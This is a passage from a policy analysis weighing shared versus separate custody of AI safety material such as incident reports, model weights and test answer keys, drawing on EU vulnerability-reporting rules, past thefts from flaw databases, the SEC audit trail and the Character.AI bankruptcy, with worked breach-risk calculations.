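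The final law kept the 24-hour deadline but restricted who sees a report. Under the European Union's *Article 16 Establishment of a single reporting platform* (2024), a manufacturer reports to one national response team (CSIRT) through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. That team passes the report to its counterparts in the countries where the product is sold. Information about a flaw without a fix must go only to people who need it, under strict security protocols. Manufacturers have to report a flaw only if a malicious actor has exploited it, which meets the experts' request to exclude good-faith research. The experts also wanted a ban on using the reports for intelligence or attack, but Article 16 does not include one.

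In exceptional cases the first team may delay passing a report on. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) allows this when the risk of sharing outweighs the benefit, limits on handling wouldn't be enough, and one of four conditions holds:

- The manufacturer expects to have a fix or other protection ready within 72 hours.
- The report contains enough information to build an attack.
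- The other teams can protect their countries with only part of the report.
- The team learned of the flaw as an intermediary between a researcher and a manufacturer who haven't yet agreed to disclose it.

A team may also withhold a report from a counterpart that has suffered a breach or can't keep secrets, for example because it relies on outdated software. This lets the teams exclude an insecure member while still sharing reports with the others. If each of 27 national teams had an independent 2% chance of a leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 42%. If a product were on sale in only five countries and only their teams received the report, the chance would be about 10%.

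The changes do less about the central list. ENISA normally sees each report at the same time as the first national team, and the delays just described don't apply to ENISA. A manufacturer can limit ENISA to an outline of the report only in narrower circumstances, such as when further sharing would create an imminent high risk. Even then, the manufacturer files through ENISA's platform. An intruder who controlled the platform might therefore read the full report, which ENISA's staff could not, unless it was encrypted so that only the national team could open it.

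If the platform is breached, the regulation's preamble says that teams should stop sharing reports through it until ENISA has restored its security, but the binding text only permits them to stop. Stopping protects new reports, but not those already stolen.

### Reporting since September 2026

ENISA's CRA Single Reporting Platform opened on September 11, 2026, the day manufacturers first had to report newly discovered exploitation of vulnerabilities within 24 hours (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). They must also send a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix. ComplexDiscovery reported that ENISA still hadn't published the platform's web address six days before the opening, and argued that fines for missing the deadlines apply only from December 2027.

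By mid-October the platform was working but basic. According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, manufacturers had to write each report in English and enter it by hand, because the platform had no automatic connection to their systems. It would accept voluntary reports of near misses and unexploited flaws later. The counter for the 72-hour deadline could mark a report overdue too early. If the platform went down, manufacturers were to wait or, in urgent cases, contact their national team directly and file the report afterwards.

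ENISA's guidance gives no count of the reports the agency has received, and its first report on trends isn't due until 2028. Outsiders therefore can't yet judge whether the warnings have prevented attacks or whether the duty has discouraged researchers, as the experts feared. ENISA tested the platform's security before the launch, with help from national teams and some manufacturers.

Two of its account rules are relevant to anyone building a similar store for AI incidents. Every user needs a second form of identification besides a password, but someone who claims to represent a manufacturer can file up to 20 reports before the national team has verified the claim. This avoids delaying urgent warnings, but 50 impostors could file 1,000 false reports, and real ones might get lost among them. Each manufacturer can also have up to 21 representatives, all able to read its submitted reports. If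 each account had a 1% chance of being compromised in a year, there would be a 19% chance that an intruder could read those reports.

### Two thefts from flaw databases

In September 2015 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, announced that an intruder had been reading restricted reports in Bugzilla, its bug-tracking system. The intruder had the password of a user with special access, who had reused it on another website that was breached. Mozilla confirmed that the access went back to September 2014 and found signs that it had begun a year earlier. The intruder had opened about 185 restricted reports.

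| Reports the Bugzilla intruder opened | Number |
|---|---|
| Restricted for reasons other than security | 110 |
| Minor security problems | 22 |
| Severe flaws that Mozilla had already fixed | 43 |
| Severe flaws still open | 10 |

Mozilla fixed seven of the ten open flaws within about five weeks of the intruder gaining access to them. The other three stayed open for 131, 157 and 335 days. Mozilla believed the intruder used one of the ten. In August 2015 an advertisement on a Russian news site exploited it to search visitors' computers for sensitive files and send them to a server that appeared to be in Ukraine. Mozilla released a fix the day after a user reported the attack. It found no evidence that anyone had used the other nine flaws.

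Reuters, citing five former Microsoft employees, reported in October 2017 that hackers had broken into the company's internal database of flaws in early 2013. The database described serious unfixed flaws in Windows and other products, and some of the former employees said little more than a password protected it. The same group had attacked Apple, Facebook and Twitter. Microsoft never publicly disclosed the extent of the breach.

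Microsoft fixed the flaws, probably within months, and compared them with attacks on other organisations during that period. Some of the flaws had been used in attacks, but Microsoft concluded that the attackers could have learned about them elsewhere. Three of the former employees told Reuters that the company had too little data to be sure. The harm is therefore uncertain and would be hard to establish in any similar case, because an attack leaves no record of where the attacker learned about the flaw.

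Each database belonged to one company, so both thefts were failures of separate custody and don't show that a shared store would have been worse. Such material does attract capable thieves, and in Mozilla's case the thief used it. Engineers need the reports to write the fixes, so the companies would still have kept their own copies, and a central platform would only have added a second place to steal from.

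Mozilla's intruder also had a long time to collect new reports. Suppose a store receives 200 reports of unfixed flaws a year and each flaw takes 30 days to fix. At any moment, it holds about 16 reports that an attacker could still use. A thief who copies the store once gets those 16, but one who keeps access for a year gets more than 200. For this kind of material, detecting an intruder quickly limits the harm more than deleting old reports does.

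### Waiting for a fix

The experts who opposed the European draft proposed that manufacturers report a flaw within 72 hours of publishing a fix. If Mozilla had sent copies of its reports to a central platform under that rule, anyone who stole them from the platform would have found the 43 fixed flaws but none of the ten open ones. Companies would probably also be more willing to report, since the report would no longer endanger their customers.

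Delaying a report hurts everyone else who has the same flaw and could have defended against it sooner. A manufacturer might also delay a fix to put off an embarrassing report, though the Cyber Resilience Act separately requires it to fix flaws without delay. A flaw can remain dangerous even after a fix is released. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw behind WannaCry two months before the attack, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

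AI models may never have a complete fix. A developer can train a model to refuse one form of a harmful request, and a week later users may find another form that works. If the model's weights are public, people can keep using the old version indefinitely. A rule for reporting AI incidents therefore needs a deadline by which the developer must report, even if it has no fix. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives those companies 90 days before it publishes a flaw.

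The custodian can also separate the warning from the details. On the first day it might tell other developers to restrict a certain kind of tool because it is under attack, and ask for the full account only once the flaw is fixed. Gold Eagle's administrators face the same choice whenever they pass on information about a flaw. Some flaws can't be handled this way, because the defensive advice reveals them.

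### Less detail

SB 53 requires an incident report to include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. A thief would learn much less from this than from an engineer's file. But short descriptions may not reveal that two incidents had the same cause, and recognising shared causes is the main purpose of pooling reports.

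Standard categories recover some of the information lost when developers withhold details. Developers could choose from a list of causes, such as a leaked access token or a misconfigured test environment, and keep the logs and the working attack on their own machines. When the custodian sees several reports in the same category, it can ask those developers for more detail. The list won't cover new kinds of failure, so the report form should also include a free-text field, which needs stricter protection than the other fields.

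Whether less detail helps or hurts depends on how it affects reporting. In the example of five developers, a custodian with every report had a 58% chance of seeing three related failures in a year. If fear of leaks led developers to report only half of those failures, the chance would fall to 19%. If a shorter form persuaded them to report everything but caused analysts to miss one related case in five, the chance would be 43%. Developers' confidence in the custodian matters even when the law requires them to report, because they can still decide how broadly to interpret the definition.

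### Removing names

The aviation system that followed the TWA crash depends on pilots who voluntarily report their own mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend a pilot's licence, began the programme in 1975. A year later NASA took over handling the reports because it has no power to punish anyone. Each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA's analysts read the report and may call the reporter with questions. Before the report enters the database, they return the strip to the reporter as a receipt and remove other details that could identify the people involved.

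The FAA may not use these reports to punish the people who file them, except in cases of accidents and crimes. It also waives the penalty for many unintentional violations if the pilot filed a report within ten days. NASA says the system has never exposed a reporter's identity in almost fifty years and well over a million reports. The finished database is public, so a thief could steal only the forms that analysts are still working on.

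But once the strip is gone, an analyst who thinks of a question a year later can't ask the reporter. Regulators also can't use the reports to find a careless airline, and because reporting is voluntary, a rise in reports may only reflect more pilots filing them, not more incidents.

Removing names protects AI developers less well than pilots, because there are far fewer developers. If six companies could have filed a report, a thief has a one in six chance of guessing which one did, and a mention of a product feature may identify the company. California will have the same problem from January 2027, when Cal OES must start publishing anonymised annual summaries. If there has been only one incident and newspapers covered it, omitting the company's name won't hide its identity. The law also forbids Cal OES to include information that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity,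 which could rule out most of the report if there are few incidents.

Employees are easier to keep anonymous than companies, since a large developer has thousands of employees. SB 53 gives them a separate reporting channel and requires the attorney general to protect their identities when summarising their reports in public. A thief who obtained the originals could expose people who reported their own employer, which might deter their colleagues from reporting more than any leak of technical detail would. The aviation method suits these reports well. For companies, SB 53 relies on penalties of up to $1 million for failing to report and offers no leniency for early admission. A penalty waiver like the FAA's would make reporting more attractive, but it would be hard to defend after an incident that killed someone.

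### Short retention and separate storage

A custodian can delete reports sooner than a developer can, because the developer normally keeps the original. The EU code requires providers to keep their records of serious incidents for at least five years. If the AI Office deletes a report and later needs it, the office can ask the developer for it again, provided that the developer still exists and has kept the record.

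The loss is greatest for rare failures. Suppose one kind of failure occurs on average once every two years across the industry. A custodian that keeps reports for one year has about a 1% chance of holding at least three cases at any time, compared with 46% for one that keeps them for five years. The custodian can avoid most of this loss by keeping the date and category of each incident for many years and deleting the full description once the flaw is fixed. Reporters are also likely to be more candid if they know when their full descriptions will be deleted.

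A thief would most want the developer's name, the method of attack and whether the flaw is still open. If the custodian stores these in separate systems, a thief who breaks into one may learn that a flaw exists but not whose it is, or that a company had an incident but not how to repeat it. Analysts also have to request the fields they are missing, which could delay them by hours in an emergency. The custodian can reduce the delay by keeping staff on call who are allowed to combine the fields for a specific incident with a second person's approval.

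Separation also fails if one account can open every system. The Bugzilla intruder logged in as someone entitled to read the reports, without breaking any encryption. Mozilla then required a second form of identification from users with special access, reduced the number of those users and limited what each could do. According to Reuters, Microsoft moved its database off the main corporate network and required two forms of identification. These changes add no work for reporters and hinder analysts very little, so a new custodian should make them before it receives its first report.

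## Choosing between shared and separate custody, with a worked case

Deciding whether to pool material involves several smaller decisions, and making them in the right order saves work. For example, a government that needs only an answer about a model doesn't have to estimate how secure a store of models would be.

### The procedure

1. Name the purpose. "Better oversight" is too vague to show what the store should hold. A usable purpose names a decision, who will make it and how soon, such as letting a regulator decide within a week whether one developer's flaw affects the other four.
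2. Ask whether the purpose needs the material or only an answer about it. The overseer can list the questions it expects to ask in the first year and mark those that a number, a visit or a supervised test would settle. If that covers eight questions out of ten, the store needs only the material for the other two.
3. Ask whether the deposit replaces a copy or adds one. Each depositor should list every copy it will keep, including backups.
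4. Estimate the chance of a breach at each depositor and at the store, over the same period and against the same attackers. The store's figure must allow for the extra attacks that a richer target attracts. Nobody knows these chances precisely, so use a low and a high figure for each.
5. Compare the possible designs, including no store at all, using the same figures.
6. Set the terms before anyone deposits anything, because depositors lose bargaining power once the custodian has their material.
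7. Write down the signs that would reverse the decision, while nobody yet has a job that depends on the store.

### Five developers and a proposed store

Suppose each of five developers has a 5% chance of a breach in a year, and a proposed store has a 2% chance. A breach at a developer exposes that developer's material, while a breach at the store exposes material from all five. For now, assume the breaches are independent.

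A developer that keeps its original and sends the store a copy escapes theft only if both places do:

**Exposure with an extra copy = 1 − (0.95 × 0.98) = 6.9%**

| Outcome in one year | Separate custody | Store holds extra copies | Store holds the only copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that thieves get a given developer's holding | 5% | 6.9% | 2% |
| Expected number of holdings stolen | 0.25 | 0.345 | 0.10 |
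| Chance that thieves get at least one holding | 23% | 24% | 2% |
| Chance that thieves get all five | About 3 in 10 million | At least 2% | 2% |

If the deposits are extra copies, the store makes every measure in the table worse, even though it is much better defended than any of its depositors. If each theft does $500 million of harm, as in earlier examples, the extra copies add $47.5 million a year to the expected loss. The store must prevent at least that much harm a year to be worth having, before counting its running costs. If it is meant to prevent an accident that would do $5 billion of harm, it must cut the yearly chance of that accident by about one percentage point.

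If the deposits replace the originals, pooling reduces the expected loss by $75 million a year, and it keeps the expected loss lower as long as the store's annual chance of a breach is below 5%. But the developers would be exchanging frequent small thefts for rare complete ones, with an 18% chance of at least one complete theft in ten years. Pooling still has the lower expected loss unless a complete theft does more than 12.5 times the harm of a theft from one developer.

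### Changing the inputs

The table shows the expected number of holdings stolen each year under different assumptions.

| Each developer's chance of a breach | Store's chance of a breach | Separate custody | Extra copies | Only copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 0.25 | 0.345 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 1% | 0.25 | 0.298 | 0.05 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.25 | 0.488 | 0.25 |
| 1% | 2% | 0.05 | 0.149 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 2% | 0.50 | 0.590 | 0.10 |

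Some developers may move their originals while others only send copies. With the initial figures of 5% and 2%, at least two of the five developers must move their originals for the store to reduce the expected number of thefts. With exactly two, the number falls only from 0.25 to 0.247.

Developers also differ in how well they defend themselves. Suppose one has a 1% chance of a breach and the other four have 6% each, so the total for separate custody stays at 0.25. Moving all five holdings into the store cuts the total to 0.10, but leaving out the best-defended developer cuts it to 0.09. That developer would double its risk by joining, so it has good reason to refuse unless the law compels it or the store offers something in return.

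The figure of 3 in 10 million also assumes no common-mode failures. If there is a 1% yearly chance of a flaw that exposes all five developers, and each developer's total risk is still 5%, the chance of losing all five holdings under separate custody is about 1%, and the store's 2% is only twice as high.

If deposits must be extra copies, the design of the store can reduce the added risk. Leaving the material with the developers and querying it there keeps the expected number of thefts at 0.25, provided that the answers reveal nothing useful to a thief. A store that holds complete copies for only 30 days a year raises it to 0.258. Three-of-five split custody raises it to 0.274, assuming each custodian has a 2% chance of a breach and a common-mode failure has a 0.5% chance. In this example, short deposits therefore carry slightly less risk than year-round split custody, unless an intruder is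 already inside the store.

### What the result means for each kind of material

| Material | Does the developer still need its own copy? | Better choice in most cases |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of current models | Yes | Leave them with the developer and inspect them there |
| Weights of retired models | No | Move them to an offline store that is safer than the developer, or delete them |
| Answer keys written by an outside tester | No | Keep the only copy offline with the tester |
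| Transcripts of dangerous answers | Seldom, once reviewers have finished | Move a small selection and delete the rest |
| Reports of flaws with no fix | Yes | Share a warning and leave the details with the developer |
| Reports of fixed flaws | Usually | Pool them in a short form |

Incident reports are still the best candidates for pooling, even though most deposits are extra copies. If stealing a short summary does a tenth as much harm as stealing the full file, a store of summaries adds $4.75 million a year to the expected loss in the example, instead of $47.5 million.

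### Who pays for security and who bears the losses

US stock exchanges and brokers have argued about both questions for years. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, required the exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a shared database to which brokers must report orders and trades in stocks and options. In 2019 its operators approved a contract that capped their liability to a broker at $500 or the broker's fees for the year, whichever was lower. The brokers' trade association, SIFMA, challenged the cap, and the operators dropped it in a settlement but then asked the SEC to let them restore it. The SEC refused in its *Order Disapproving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2021) because the operators had not shown that the cap was consistent with securities law.

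The operators' consultants, Charles River Associates, had argued that regulation already gave the operators enough reason to protect the data, and that investors would end up paying for any lawsuits. An economist whose analysis SIFMA submitted replied that whoever controls the data should bear the losses, because an operator that doesn't bear them will spend too little on security.

The five-developer case shows how much such a limit can weaken the incentive. If the store holds the only copies, cutting its chance of a breach from 2% to 1% saves the depositors an expected $25 million a year, but it saves a custodian that owes each of them at most $500 only $25.

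Unlimited liability wouldn't solve the problem either, because a custodian with few assets can't pay for a $2.5 billion theft. Charles River pointed out that the audit trail's operator had no reserve large enough to cover a major loss, so the threat of lawsuits might not change its behaviour. The operator had also bought all the cyber insurance it could get and still feared large losses. A more realistic term is a bond that the custodian forfeits after a breach. With a $50 million bond, the same improvement in security would be worth $500,000 a year to the custodian. That is far less than the benefit to depositors, so the contract must also set minimum defences. A government that orders the deposits should cover losses beyond the bond.

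The parties also need a way to tell where a theft happened. In the example, if a developer keeps its original and the material leaks, there is only a 29% chance that the store was breached that year, so the custodian can plausibly blame the developer. Marking the deposited copy would help settle the dispute.

In 2016 the SEC expected the audit trail to cost about $55.8 million a year to run, but the first budget for 2025 exceeded $248 million, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). One cause was much higher trading volume than the SEC had anticipated. In June 2026 SIFMA (2026) asked the SEC to take over the funding and eventually run the store itself. This would save SIFMA's members money, but SIFMA also argues, soundly, that a regulator is more careful about what it collects when it pays from its own budget.

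If a legislature fixes the budget while the holdings grow, a breach becomes more likely. The overseer should therefore pay for whatever it requires developers to deposit, and a rule should require security spending to rise with the value of the holdings. If there isn't enough money, the custodian should stop accepting deposits.

### Independent audits and attack tests

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, compares how US authorities and industry groups enforce security in high-risk sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It concludes that an effective regime needs a capable body in charge, clear security requirements, checks on compliance and penalties. The study covers rules for companies that guard their own material, but a shared store needs the same four things.

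Their clearest lesson is that organisations shouldn't certify themselves. The US health department at first relied mainly on hospitals and insurers to assess their own protection of patient records. When it began auditing a sample of them, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. The Defense Department also let contractors attest to their own security, until audits in 2019 found that some lacked multifactor authentication or adequate protection for sensitive information. Many contractors must now pass an outside assessment before they can win a contract.

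Audits can fail too. Mitch and colleagues cite tests of the scanning tools that companies use to show they protect payment card data. Some tools missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates. The health department once had only 60 investigators for more than a million organisations. A single store is much easier to inspect thoroughly, as long as the inspectors test its defences themselves instead of reading its policies.

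Overseers can also neglect their own rules. The Department of Homeland Security had not reviewed or updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade, according to a 2020 audit that Mitch and colleagues cite. Less than four years later, an intruder broke into the department's store of those plants' security assessments. The custodian therefore needs an auditor that it doesn't choose, and depositors should receive the findings directly.

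Mitch and colleagues expect government-enforced standards to provide the most security but impose the heaviest burden. They think an industry-led certificate would probably be weaker because companies could refuse to take part. The electricity industry's voluntary rules had this problem until Congress made them enforceable in 2005. The researchers found too little public data on security performance to establish which approach works best, but their judgements still give depositors a reason to ask whether an industry body, such as the one OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning, could penalise a member that failed an audit.

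An attack test, in which a hired team tries to break in, is the most direct check, but it can't prove that a store is as safe as the example assumes. If the store has a 20% chance of a serious attempt each year and a 2% chance of a breach, one attempt in ten succeeds. To show with 95% confidence that attackers succeed no more often than that, the custodian would have to defeat 29 independent test attacks in a row. Depositors will learn more from how long the team stayed inside before anyone noticed and how quickly the custodian closed the gaps it found.

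Even so, an audit before the first deposit can save depositors a lot of money. Suppose they think the store's annual chance of a breach is equally likely to be 1% or 9%. The average is 5%, so moving their originals there offers no advantage over separate custody. If an audit showed which figure was right, they would join only if the risk was 1%, and their expected losses would fall from 0.25 to 0.15 holdings a year. At $500 million a holding, that saves $50 million a year.

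Regulators in the sectors that Mitch and colleagues studied used fines sparingly and usually gave organisations a plan and a deadline for repairs. The custodian's contract can do the same, and can stop new deposits if the custodian misses the deadline.

### Limits on deposits and notice to depositors

A store tends to collect more than it needs when nobody has to justify each item. The original plan for the audit trail included investors' social security numbers, dates of birth, names and addresses. The SEC dropped the requirement to collect social security numbers and dates of birth in 2020, and did the same for US investors' names and addresses in 2025. In January 2026 it also let the operators remove names and addresses already in the store. To identify investors, regulators have continued to use other sources, including an older system for requesting records from brokers. It would have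 been safer to start with requests and add personal data to the store only if requests proved too slow.

Removing this data didn't end the concern about theft. SIFMA's *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* welcomed the change but still called the audit trail "a rich target for hackers", because the order records are themselves sensitive. A safety store should likewise have a written list of what it accepts, a cap on the total and a deletion date for each item. For incident reports, that date should depend on whether the flaw has a fix. The custodian should return or destroy anything outside the list, since depositors sometimes send a whole folder when only one page is required.

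Depositors need to hear about a suspected breach before anyone can prove it. CISA took nearly five months to warn the chemical companies. It never confirmed a theft, so a contract that required notice only of confirmed thefts might not have required any warning. Twenty-four hours from the first credible sign of a breach is a reasonable limit. The first message can be short, but it must identify the deposits at risk so that developers can cancel access tokens, withdraw test questions or speed up a fix.

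Early notice will produce false alarms. If each one costs each of the five developers $20,000 in staff time, ten a year would cost them $1 million in total, which is small beside the losses in the example. The custodian should keep depositors' emergency contacts outside the store, so it can still reach them if it has to shut the store down. It should also regularly send depositors a record of who opened their material and, unless the law forbids it, tell them when a court or government demands that material.

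### When the custodian closes

A custodian's promises may not bind whoever takes over its files. Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) announced that it would try to sell substantially all of its assets free of other parties' claims. The notice appeared on November 5 and gave most parties until November 18 to object.

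Users had reason to think their conversations were private. Character.AI's privacy policy stated, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration" (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). But the policy also let the company transfer personal data if someone bought the business. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the policy "ambiguous" and noted that the company had updated it in July while looking for a buyer.

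In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for anyone who acquired the platform and its data. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's standard contract for bidders contained none of them, so any protection would have to come from elsewhere, such as the court's order approving a sale. The company then chose an opening bidder that had existed for one day. By late November, 42 attorneys general were objecting to the sale, which covered more than 21 million US accounts. They said nothing in the proposed deal limited what the buyer could do with the data.

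The objections had some effect. According to *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026), the court ordered the appointment of an independent ombudsman to review any sale of user data. On December 2 the company named the same bidder as the winner, with an offer of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said the buyer would keep the service running and receive users' data, but not the accounts or data of anyone under 18. The court was due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8.

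Character.AI was a consumer business that owned much of what it sold, but a custodian doesn't need to own its deposits. Its contract should state that it holds them in trust, because creditors generally can't claim property that a bankrupt company holds for someone else. Courts have less experience with digital copies of test results than with money or goods, so depositors should also encrypt whatever the custodian doesn't need to read and keep the keys themselves. A buyer then couldn't open the encrypted files. Encryption works for escrowed weights but not for incident reports that the custodian's analysts read every day.

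Returning or deleting the files may not be enough. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, argues that erasing children's chats wouldn't remove what the company's models had learned from them. He points to two earlier cases in which US regulators ordered companies to destroy models and algorithms built from improperly obtained data. A safety custodian might train a model on deposited transcripts to recognise dangerous answers, and its analysts will write notes. The closure terms should cover models, notes and backups. The custodian also needs to record which deposits went into each model, or nobody will know which models to destroy.

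Public stores can close too. In August 2026 the SEC's chair said the agency would rescind the 2012 rule that created the audit trail and restructure the system (Roland, 2026, *US SEC’s Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says*). The store of chemical security records stayed connected for almost six months after its legal authority expired, until an intruder found it. If a store has a 2% yearly risk of exposing everything, keeping it idle for six months carries a 1% risk and brings no benefit.

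The closure plan should therefore start automatically when the custodian's funding or authority ends. The custodian would disconnect the store that day and return or destroy the deposits within a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, while an outside auditor watches. It should set aside the money for this when custody begins, because a failing institution won't have it later. If the material must be kept, the depositors should approve the next custodian in advance and be able to veto any other.

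### Signs that should reverse the decision

In the five-developer case, a depositor that had moved its original should consider taking it back if any of these happens:

- The auditor's estimate of the store's yearly chance of a breach reaches 5%, or the depositor's own chance falls to 2%.
- The custodian misses the deadline for repairing a serious weakness, or refuses an attack test.
- The holdings grow for a year without a matching rise in security spending.
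- The custodian comes under the control of a competitor or a government that the depositor doesn't trust.

Overseers should check whether developers have kept their originals and whether anyone is using the stored material. If four of the five developers have kept their originals, the expected number of thefts is 0.296 a year, higher than with no store. If nobody has used the material for a year, the purpose for holding it has probably ended, or an answer from the developer would have been enough.

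A decision to stay out may also need to change. A developer that suffers a breach, or learns that its yearly risk is closer to 10% than 5%, gains much more by moving retired models and old test results to a safer custodian. An overseer that relies on visits should reconsider a store if a developer deletes records that an investigation needs, or repeatedly delays answering.
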